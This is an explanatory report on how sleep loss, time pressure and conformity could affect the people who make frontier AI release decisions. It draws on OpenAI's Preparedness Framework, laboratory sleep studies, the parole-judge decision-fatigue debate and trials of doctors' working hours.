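# Fatigue, conformity and decision quality in frontier AI release decisions

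## How frontier AI release decisions are made, and what makes one good

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. The abilities that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, so the companies test new models for dangerous abilities before customers get them. Only a few people at each company then decide what the results mean and what to do about them, which is called a release decision, or deployment call. By some accounts, they make it during very long working weeks and close to a launch date. Researchers have studied tiredness, haste and conformity for decades, mostly in hospitals, cockpits and psychology laboratories, but hardly at all in frontier AI companies.

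Release decisions include whether to launch a model publicly, delay it, restrict who may use it or for what, begin using it internally, or withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures its tests had missed, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, and planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

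Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders rarely see it begin. But a capable model can do damage from inside a company's network before any customer uses it. The decision to pause a training run is closely related to these decisions because it depends on much the same evidence. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

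### From the tests to the board at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it still applied to Astra in September 2026 and has said it will revise. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards while still in development.

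OpenAI's assessment starts with automated tests. For each one, staff set in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous behavior. The scores alone do not determine the decision. OpenAI calls it a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and fatigue might impair that kind of judgment.

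Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations in this information. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

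The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary.

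The parties that handle a release are less independent of each other than they look on paper. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who objects may therefore be opposing a plan that the person who appointed them badly wants to go ahead. The framework also sets no minimum time for members to read a report, and has no step where they write down their own view before hearing anyone else's. It does have a fast track for cases where a severe risk develops suddenly and the group must work urgently.

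OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are substantive, but people would probably have to apply them in a hurry, just after a rival's launch.

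OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company also promises to justify in writing each decision to accept risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This record is useful because a later reviewer can check it against what the decision-makers knew at the time.

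Some decisions must now be made much faster. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, the most serious alerts about a model's behavior during training page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Someone too tired to work out what has happened should therefore end up pausing it. The launch decision has a partial equivalent, since OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence rules it out.

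Anthropic and Google DeepMind use broadly similar decision chains, and OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel Anthropic's policy. Under that policy as it stood in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left approval to internal governance councils instead of a named officer.

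### Judging the decision apart from the result

Decision quality means how well a choice used the available evidence, time and options, regardless of how it turned out. Judging a choice separately from its outcome is the hard part.

The outcome of a single release is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. In an invented example, one company launches on the Friday it promised investors, with half of the cybersecurity results unread. Those results, properly understood, implied a one in five chance that the model would help cause a serious attack within a year, but no attack happens. A second company reads all its results, delays its launch by three weeks, repairs two faults and limits access, which lowers the chance to one in fifty, but an attack happens anyway. Newspapers will treat the first company as bold and the second as negligent. Yet if each decision could be repeated a hundred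 times, the first would lead to about twenty attacks and the second to about two.

Psychologists call the newspapers' mistake outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five studies, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Students read about medical decisions and gambles and rated the thinking behind them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the result was no further evidence of the quality of the choice. They still rated the thinking as better when things went well, including those who, when asked, agreed that outcomes should not count.

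Unlike those students, outsiders usually cannot see how a company decided, so the result is some evidence for them, but an attack is much stronger evidence than a year without one. Suppose an observer thinks a given company is equally likely to be the careful one or the reckless one in the example above. After a year without an attack, the probability that it is the careful one rises only from 50% to 55%, because most reckless releases don't lead to an attack either. After an attack, the probability that it is the reckless one rises to 91%. Ten releases in a row without an attack would raise the probability that the company is careful to about 88%, but only if every release carried the same risk. Frontier releases don't, since each generation of models can do more than the one before.

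OpenAI's account of its early releases fits this. In April 2025 the company wrote that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. So in the areas the framework tracks, the long run of launches up to then was harmless mostly because the models were weak. The record would have looked much the same whether the people approving the launches were rested and independent or exhausted and deferential.

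A better test is how the deciders used the information they had. This includes whether they read the reports or only a summary, whether anybody asked for another test when a result was ambiguous, and whether a delay or a restricted launch was ever a real option. OpenAI says it documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so a reviewer with access could answer some of these questions. But the records could look orderly even if the group had reached its conclusion at the outset.

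### Hours and strain

The evidence that people at these companies are overworked comes from journalists. In a Wall Street Journal story, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Several top researchers compared the situation to war. The executives' hours are relevant here because executives make release decisions. However, Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) reported that hours like these appear limited to a small set of very sought-after experts, some of whom earn seven figures.

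In August 2026 the BBC published accounts from current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that lasted for weeks. A former OpenAI technical employee, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and remembered regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment. In September 2026 the Financial Times also reported strain among company staff and government testers.

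When people work long hours may matter more than how many hours they work in total. *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes a former OpenAI employee who now works 50 to 60 hours in an ordinary week at an AI startup, and considerably more in the "sprints" before a launch. If the large AI companies follow the same pattern, their staff work the longest weeks just when test reports come in and someone has to act on them.

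Someone who works 100 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has 12 hours a week left for meals, washing, travel and everything else, which is less than two hours a day. Very few people live like that for long, so someone working 100 hours probably sleeps less. At 80 hours of work, 32 hours remain, and a person with a short commute and no small children could sleep normally. The reported range therefore includes both people who are probably short of sleep and people who may not be, and nobody has published data that would show where a particular executive falls within it.

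The reported hours may also be too high. John Robinson and colleagues compared people's estimates of their working week with time diaries in *The overestimated workweek revisited* (2011), and found that the longer the week people claimed, the more they tended to overstate it. The interviewees aren't a random sample either. People who agree to talk to a reporter about overwork are probably more overworked than most, and some had already left their jobs. TechSpot doesn't identify any of the BBC's interviewees as someone who approves releases. The only person in its account who mentions sleep is Amin Shali, who said his had improved since he left Google in May. He was complaining about failing internal engineering systems that kept engineers up through the night, not about launch decisions.

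So the reports make it plausible that some deciders were tired, but do not show that any were. No published study appears to have measured sleep, time pressure or conformity among the people who decide on frontier releases. Such a study would be difficult to run because the group is tiny, its deliberations are confidential, and its membership changes. Twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to a Business Insider count cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Outsiders also often cannot tell whom to study. For example, OpenAI wrote its posts on the Astra delays and launch as "we" and named no one who had made the decision.

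### Three conditions and borrowed evidence

The remaining evidence comes from other settings and concerns sleep loss, time pressure and conformity. Sleep loss can be acute (one or more nights without sleep) or chronic (too little sleep each night for days or weeks). The reported sprints suggest mainly the chronic kind. Time pressure means having less time to gather or judge evidence than one would choose to take. People conform to a group either to avoid disapproval (normative influence) or because they take the others' view as evidence (informational influence). Informational influence can be sensible, for example when an adviser defers to a colleague who knows more about biological weapons.

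The studies of these conditions differ from a release decision in ways that could make errors either more or less likely. Laboratory tasks often last minutes and usually have a right answer, so an experimenter can count mistakes. A release decision can take weeks, relies on written reports, and may never be clearly shown to be right or wrong. The slower pace ought to help, since people can reread a document after a night's sleep and a colleague can catch what they missed. Experience might also help, or it might make a tired expert overconfident.

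Having several layers of review is the best reason to think that one exhausted person would do little harm, but the layers protect well only when reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers would each miss a warning sign one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 125 cases. If they have all worked through the same sprint, face the same Friday deadline and take their cue from whoever speaks first, the chance that all three miss it can rise toward one in five. Sleep loss, time pressure and conformity can each produce such shared errors, and a sprint before a launch could bring all three conditions at once, though most experiments examine them one at a time.

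## What sleep loss and mental tiredness do to judgment

An executive who feels exhausted a week before a launch may have slept five hours a night all month, stayed up all last night, or slept normally but be worn out by the job. These conditions affect judgment differently, and researchers know much more about some of them than about others.

Laboratories have mainly studied acute sleep loss (sleep deprivation) rather than the chronic sleep loss (sleep restriction) that pre-launch sprints probably cause. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a 2022 review, explains that keeping people up all night produces large effects in less time.

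Alertness also depends on the time of day. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) describes a standard model in which the pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and the body clock adds a daily rise and fall in alertness. The clock's low point usually comes in the last hours of the night. A researcher who got up at 7 a.m. and is still reading test results at 5 a.m. has been awake for 22 hours and is near that low point. By late morning the clock is raising alertness again, so the researcher may feel better despite having been awake even longer.

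For the first half hour or so after waking, and sometimes longer, people are slow and muddled, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. It tends to be worse after deep sleep and in people who are already short of sleep. It could matter a lot in an emergency, though it hardly matters for a scheduled launch meeting. Somebody at OpenAI woken at 4 a.m. by a serious alert could be muddled for most of the 30 minutes allowed for checking it.

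Burnout develops over months, and a burned-out person may still be sleeping eight hours a night. The World Health Organization describes it as the result of chronic workplace stress, with exhaustion, growing cynicism about the job, and a sense of getting less done. Many studies of burnout and performance survey people only once, so they can't show whether burnout causes mistakes, mistakes cause burnout, or a badly run workplace causes both. This is speculative, but the cynicism might do more harm to a release decision than the exhaustion, because a reviewer who no longer expects objections to change anything has little reason to raise one.

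Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people out over the course of a day, even if they slept well. The evidence for this popular idea is far weaker than the evidence on the effects of sleep loss.

### Two weeks of short nights

In the most informative experiment on sleep restriction, Van Dongen and colleagues had healthy adults live in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania for 20 days. After three normal nights, 13 participants were limited to four hours in bed per night for 14 nights, 13 to six hours and 9 to eight hours. Staff monitored them around the clock and allowed no naps. In a companion experiment, other volunteers stayed awake for three nights in a row. The two experiments together had 48 participants, aged 21 to 38.

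Every two hours the participants took a set of tests. The main one was the psychomotor vigilance test, in which they spent ten minutes pressing a button as soon as a signal appeared. Researchers count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. The test is sensitive to sleepiness because it is dull, so nothing in it helps a sleepy person stay alert.

Lapses increased day after day in the groups with four and six hours in bed, fastest in the four-hour group, and were still increasing when the two weeks ended. Scores on the other mental tests also fell. By the end, these two groups were doing as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. The eight-hour group also got very slightly worse.

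Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose after the first short nights and then barely changed, and the four-hour group did not rate itself significantly sleepier than the six-hour group. They knew they were tired but mostly didn't notice that their performance was getting worse. A safety lead who says in the third week of a sprint that she has gotten used to five hours a night may be describing her feelings accurately, but that is poor evidence about her performance.

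The researchers found that lapses grew almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours a night in bed is up for 18 hours a day, about 2.2 hours over that limit, and builds up an excess of about 30 hours in 14 days. With four hours in bed, the excess is about 58 hours. A person who gets up at 7 a.m., works through the night and goes to bed at 11 p.m. the next day has an excess of about 24 hours. On this model, two weeks of six-hour nights cause roughly as many lapses as one all-nighter, though few people would treat them as equally serious. But the formula comes from a small number of young adults doing a reaction test, and extending it to a six-week sprint would be guesswork.

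Not everyone accepts that the damage keeps growing. The British sleep researcher James Horne has argued that the brain needs only the first part of the night, "core" sleep, to work properly, and that people can adapt to losing the rest. He first put core sleep at four to five hours, then raised it to six after evidence that deficits mounted at the lower figure. Several experiments before 1980 found that short nights did little harm, but as Van Dongen and colleagues point out, few kept people in a laboratory to make sure they stuck to the schedule and avoided caffeine.

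A better-controlled experiment by Drake and colleagues gives some support to adaptation. It compared losing eight hours of sleep in one night, over two nights with four hours in bed each, and over four nights with six hours each. Performance suffered least when the loss was slowest. Van Dongen and colleagues replied that this shows adaptation only if everybody needs eight hours and each lost hour does the same harm. In their own data, one brain-wave sign of sleepiness did not increase with the amount of sleep lost, as if the brain had adjusted, but lapses kept increasing.

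Belenky's team ran a similar experiment with 66 volunteers, who spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) reported that lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group. People with five or seven hours slowed down at first and then seemed to settle at a lower level of performance. The results of the two best experiments therefore differ on whether moderate restriction causes a continuing decline or a drop followed by a plateau, but in both, people didn't return to normal by getting used to short sleep.

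People don't recover quickly from a run of short nights. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an early experiment in which one recovery sleep did not undo the deficits from a week of five-hour nights. People seem to recover more easily from a single all-nighter. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, published in 2026, researchers kept 40 people awake for 40 hours, then gave them a three-hour night followed by an eight-hour night. After the three-hour night, their reaction times were back to normal but they still made too many errors. After the eight-hour night, all the measures had recovered. Sending executives home to sleep before a launch meeting would therefore help someone who was up all night more than someone three weeks into a sprint. After only a few hours of sleep, though, people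 may look recovered to their colleagues because they respond at their usual speed, even if they are still making too many errors.

People also differ widely in how well they cope with sleep loss. Van Dongen and colleagues found differences in vulnerability that weren't explained by how much sleep each person needed. These differences are fairly stable, so someone who copes badly with one sleepless night will probably cope badly with the next. But self-ratings of sleepiness don't reliably identify the people whose performance suffers most. The leaders of companies known for long hours may be unusually resistant to sleep loss, since people who couldn't tolerate it may have left, or they may only think they are resistant.

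### Which abilities suffer

A launch decision depends little on quick reactions, so it matters whether sleep loss harms complex thinking as much as it harms attention. Lim and Dinges's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010) combined 70 articles covering 1,533 participants who had stayed awake for up to 48 hours. It expressed each effect in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. A score of −0.5 means that people did half a standard deviation worse without sleep. The meta-analysis did not cover anything resembling a release decision, so the counterparts in the last column are rough.

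| Type of task | Example | Accuracy | Speed | Possible counterpart in a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Pressing a button at a signal | −0.76 (lapses) | −0.73 | Watching for alerts, reading long logs |
| Working memory | Holding a few items in mind and comparing them | −0.56 | −0.52 | Comparing figures from two reports |
| Complex attention | Responding to some signals and ignoring others | −0.48 | −0.31 | Spotting one odd result among many normal ones |
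| Short-term memory | Recalling a list of words | −0.38 | none given | Remembering what a briefing covered |
| Processing speed | Doing many simple sums | −0.25, not significant | −0.30 | Getting through a backlog of results |
| Reasoning | Solving logic problems | −0.13, not significant | none given | Checking that a safety case's conclusion follows |

If scores followed a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person would have more lapses of attention than about 78% of rested people. On reasoning, that person would do worse than 55% of rested people, where 50% would mean no effect.

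The small effect on reasoning is only limited reassurance for executives, who spend more time weighing arguments than watching screens. It comes from only 12 results, which Lim and Dinges thought might be too few to detect a real effect. Some individual studies found no change, and others found a drop of more than a full standard deviation. Most importantly, Lim and Dinges left out all studies of decision-making, because the tasks and measures varied so much that averaging them made little sense. The small effect was measured on puzzles with fixed rules and all the necessary facts supplied, unlike the problems a safety advisory group faces.

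Researchers have three main explanations for why sleep loss impairs some tasks more than others. One is that monotonous tasks are boring, so people have to make an effort to pay attention, which is hard without sleep. Another is that sleep loss particularly affects the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and flexible thinking. The third is that sleep loss mainly lowers alertness, and other abilities fail because they depend on it. Lim and Dinges note that these explanations can all be partly true.

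If tired people do badly mainly because they are bored, a tense meeting about whether to release a model should keep them reasonably sharp, and the danger is in the hours they spent beforehand reading the appendices. If fatigue separately impairs flexible thinking, they may also judge poorly in the meeting, however gripping it is.

Newer reviews have mostly confirmed that sleep loss affects attention most. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (Wüst et al., 2024) pooled 44 studies of people who slept two to six hours for one night. According to a summary by the European Sleep Research Society (ESRS), the short night made people sleepier and less alert but may not have harmed their performance on more complex tasks, though fewer studies had tested those. Short nights also make people slightly worse at forming new memories, which could matter to anyone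 who has to absorb several hundred pages in a few days.

Another recent review, *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control*, combined 24 studies with 712 participants and found that sleep loss moderately impaired people's ability to hold back a response. The task in these experiments resembles stopping a launch mostly in name. Participants try not to press a key in the fraction of a second after a stop signal, while an executive who cancels a launch has days to think about it, and the obstacles are more likely to be investors and a marketing schedule.

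### Changing course when the facts change

Two small experiments used tasks closer to an executive's work, and both suggest that sleep-deprived people have trouble abandoning a plan that has stopped working.

In 1999 Yvonne Harrison and James Horne published *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making*. Ten trained and highly motivated volunteers played a realistic marketing game that required them to keep revising their plans as new information about the market arrived. Each played once during 36 hours without sleep and once over the same period with normal sleep. The game involved a lot of reading, so Harrison and Horne also tested the volunteers' critical reasoning about written material, to check whether any failure came from not understanding the information.

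The volunteers' reasoning scores held up without sleep, but after 32 to 36 hours awake their play in the game collapsed, even though they were still trying hard. They became rigid, repeated moves that had already failed and struggled to see that the situation had changed.

This result is the most worrying one for a release decision, because the volunteers could still follow an argument. Suppose that for three weeks a company's tests show that a new model is well below its threshold for dangerous cyberattacks. Staff write the safety case, and the company books a launch for Friday. On Wednesday, outside testers report that with better tools, the model completes attacks it had failed before. A tired reviewer rereads the safety case and correctly finds that its conclusion follows from its premises, but one of those premises is now false. The reviewer has to notice this and reopen a question that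 everyone had treated as closed.

The experiment had only ten participants, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. The collapse came after a day and a half without sleep, longer than most executives are likely to go before a launch. The players also had to act quickly on their own, while a release committee can postpone its decision until the next morning.

Paul Whitney and colleagues studied the same weakness with a simpler task in 2015. They randomly assigned 26 adults either to stay awake for 62 hours or to sleep normally. The participants saw numbers on a screen and had to learn, from small gains and losses, which ones to respond to and which to ignore. Then the experimenters reversed the rule without warning. Rested people adapted, but sleep-deprived people largely failed to. The sleep-deprived group's bodies also reacted less strongly when they learned whether they had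 been right or wrong, which the researchers called "feedback blunting".

Later work has found similar problems. The 2023 review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* proposes that sleep-deprived people, somewhat like patients with amnesia, have difficulty forming new links between choices and their results, which would explain why they can often still reason from rules they already know. In a 2024 experiment, *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, volunteers used negative feedback less well after only eight hours of deprivation, while a loss of alertness appeared consistently only after 15 to 20 hours. In a brain-imaging study that the University of Ottawa summarized, one night without sleep weakened the brain's response to both wins and losses.

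There is good reason to doubt that all of this carries over to release decisions. Participants in these tasks discover by trial and error that something has changed, often within seconds and only from small gains and losses. A test report can state in its first sentence that the earlier conclusion was wrong, so its readers don't have to learn this from feedback. A company that writes clear reports may therefore avoid much of the problem. The laboratory result seems to apply better to ambiguous evidence, such as a few odd transcripts that fit the old conclusion badly without contradicting it.

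Studies of decision-making in general have had mixed results. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants, all from 2014 or later. Sleep loss was associated with worse decisions in 16 studies and had no significant effect in six. Nine found that people took more risks. These counts are a crude measure because they weight small and large studies equally, and journals tend to publish positive results more readily. Most of the studies used gambling games, where taking more risks isn't always a mistake and may not predict whether someone would accept more risk on behalf of the public.

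In one study, lost sleep made men take more risks and women fewer. If that result holds up, tiredness could make some people reckless about launching and others too cautious, and both groups would use the evidence less well.

Some of these studies concern the short nights that AI workers describe. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues report two in which several nights of partial sleep loss did more harm than one night without sleep. People took more risks in one study, and in the other they became worse at combining several sources of information to judge a probability, a task similar to what an advisory group does with a set of test results. But people who lost only an hour a night for several nights did as well as rested people on a gambling task.

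Other evidence is less alarming. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* reports an experiment in which 25 people spent four hours in bed on each of two nights. They gambled 37% of the time afterward, compared with 40% after normal sleep, a difference well within chance. Whether a choice was described as a gain or a loss swayed them, but no more than when they were rested. The task gave no feedback, so these findings fit the idea that tired people mainly have trouble learning from results. Two nights of short sleep may also be too few to show an effect.

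Much less research has examined how weeks of short sleep affect the way people revise a belief as evidence arrives. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (2025) describes this as a gap, although earlier experiments had linked restricted sleep to more risk-taking and heavier use of mental shortcuts. In the new experiment, as the title indicates, short sleep made people more sensitive to rewards while they updated their beliefs. A laboratory reward is too unlike a product launch for this result to support the claim that short sleep makes executives more easily swayed by launch revenue.

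Sleep loss seems most likely to harm how people prepare for a release decision, when they read long documents and look for anomalies, and how they respond to late evidence that contradicts the plan. It seems least likely to harm their ability to check a clear written argument. Tired people may also take more advice from others, which helps only if the advisers are right. None of these experiments shows how often a real committee would decide differently if its members slept more. Hospitals have come closest to testing that, by limiting doctors' working hours.

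### Decision fatigue and the parole judges

In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of Israeli parole hearings that made decision fatigue famous. They analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, whose days were divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the share returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions had worn the judges out, so they fell back on the easiest option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

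This explanation holds only if the cases late in a session resembled the early ones. If it were right, it would be alarming for AI companies, because a chief executive might make dozens of decisions before the one about a dangerous model, and the easy option then might be to keep to the launch date.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won parole about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The approval rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never tired. This can't be the whole explanation, because the approval rate fell to nearly zero, well below 15%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for legal representation.

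Andreas Glöckner pointed out a further problem in 2016. Favorable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for unfavorable ones. A judge with six minutes left before lunch, who can tell from the file roughly how long the next case will take, might hear a short case, which will probably end in a refusal, but leave a long one until after lunch. The last cases before lunch would then be nearly all refusals, and the first ones afterward would include more approvals, even if the judge never got tired. Glöckner simulated this kind of planning and found that it could produce part of the drop in favorable rulings. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of fatigue, though a smaller effect remains possible.

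Later studies of judges have had mixed results, as Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues note in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025). Yet some papers still present the parole result as a demonstration of decision fatigue, including *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026).

The theory behind it has fared worse. Roy Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists call this ego depletion. In a typical experiment, half the participants start with a task that requires self-control, such as suppressing a habit, and half with an easier version. Everyone then does a second demanding task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

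Many small studies reported that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same experiment with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. Baumeister objected that the first task wasn't a good way to deplete anyone. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, led a larger test designed to address such complaints, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The results, published in 2021, showed an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the effect the theory predicted.

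These results make it unlikely that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken self-control in the next few minutes. They don't rule out an effect of tiredness after a 14-hour day, since no participant had one. Decision fatigue could also exist even if Baumeister's theory is wrong. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on a different idea, that careful thinking feels harder as people tire, so they gather less information and rely more on what they already expected. For someone deciding on a release, that might mean skimming the new results and assuming the model is as safe as the last one.

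The researchers tested this on nurses who answer 1177, Sweden's medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale, and take about 21 calls in a typical shift. The data covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. A journal had approved the researchers' hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, so they couldn't try many analyses and report whichever one worked.

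Andersson and colleagues' main test used the early afternoon, when shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked about half an hour and taken about four. The phone system passed callers to both groups in an essentially random order, which removes the problem that undermined the parole study. The researchers expected tired nurses to give their own usual rating for each type of complaint more often, and to be more cautious by rating calls as more urgent. They also compared calls before and after breaks in busy periods.

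The researchers found no evidence of decision fatigue in the nurses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Morning-shift nurses rated calls only 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, and nurses were slightly less likely to fall back on their usual rating before a break than after it.

The nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m. and 21.1% around midnight. This is more likely because different people call at night, when ordinary clinics are closed, than because tired nurses became more cautious. Someone who compared only the times of day would probably mistake the difference for an effect of fatigue. Much of the other evidence is open to the same mistake. Doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day, for example, but their patients may also differ by then.

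The evidence closest to office work comes from finance. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, from 2026, covers 23 articles, including one that analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts. Analysts who had already issued many forecasts that day were less accurate and relied more on shortcuts. Forecasts can eventually be checked against actual earnings, whereas urgency ratings usually can't be shown to be right or wrong. But an analyst may issue many forecasts in one day because many companies have just reported their results. The later forecasts are then also more rushed, so time pressure could explain the pattern instead of decision fatigue.

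The Swedish study has limits too. It didn't measure how tired the nurses felt or whether their ratings were correct, and software guided them through each call. A nurse near the end of an ordinary shift that included a lunch break is also much better rested than someone in the third week of a sprint. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that several hours of decisions reliably change people's judgment, but it provides little evidence about the effects of several weeks without enough sleep.

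A chief executive who gets up at 5 a.m. and approves a launch at 11 p.m. has been awake for 18 hours. That time awake is a better reason to wait until morning than the number of decisions the executive has made that day.

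## What limits on doctors' working hours achieved

Hospitals provide the best real-world test of whether rest improves serious decisions. Young doctors often work through the night, their mistakes can kill people, and researchers can observe them and count those mistakes. Some hospitals have let researchers assign working schedules at random, so differences in errors are less likely to come from differences between doctors or patients.

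In the United States, doctors train in hospitals as residents for several years after medical school, and first-year residents are called interns. In 2003, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which sets the rules for this training, limited residents to 80 hours a week and 30 hours a shift, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)*. In 2011, the council limited interns to 16 hours a shift. In 2017, it dropped that limit and again allowed all residents to work 24 to 28 hours in a row.

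Even the 2011 rules were loose by international standards. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for a large American trial, notes that Europe, New Zealand and some Canadian provinces set much lower weekly limits. The European Union's limit is 48 hours. Journalists have reported working weeks of 80 to 100 hours at AI companies, which is at or above the American limit of 80 hours for trainee doctors.

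### Shorter shifts in Boston

The trial that most clearly favors shorter shifts took place in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) compared the hospital's traditional schedule with a new one. On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns staying overnight, and each was scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the same work, and each was scheduled for 60 to 63 hours a week, with about 16 hours in a row. Every intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new schedule in the other, with the pairing chosen at random.

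The interns often stayed later than planned, but the new schedule still cut their working week by nearly 20 hours and gave them nearly an hour more sleep a day.

Doctors hired as observers followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in total. Because the observers could see which schedule an intern was working, two other doctors who didn't know the schedule rated each incident. The researchers counted an error as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

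Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, a 26% reduction (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). Senior residents and other staff did not make more errors while the interns worked shorter shifts, so the interns' errors had not just shifted to their colleagues.

Diagnostic errors are the most relevant to a release decision because they involve gathering and interpreting evidence. Interns made 24 serious diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule and 3 on the new one, and the rate was 5.6 times as high on the traditional schedule. With only three errors in one group, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. In most of the published examples, an intern failed to check something. One didn't check a patient's laboratory results for 36 hours, and another never examined a patient's back and missed the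 rash that pointed to Lyme disease. This fits the finding from laboratory studies that sleep loss harms attention more than reasoning. A similar error before a launch would be a reviewer never opening the appendix that contains the bad result.

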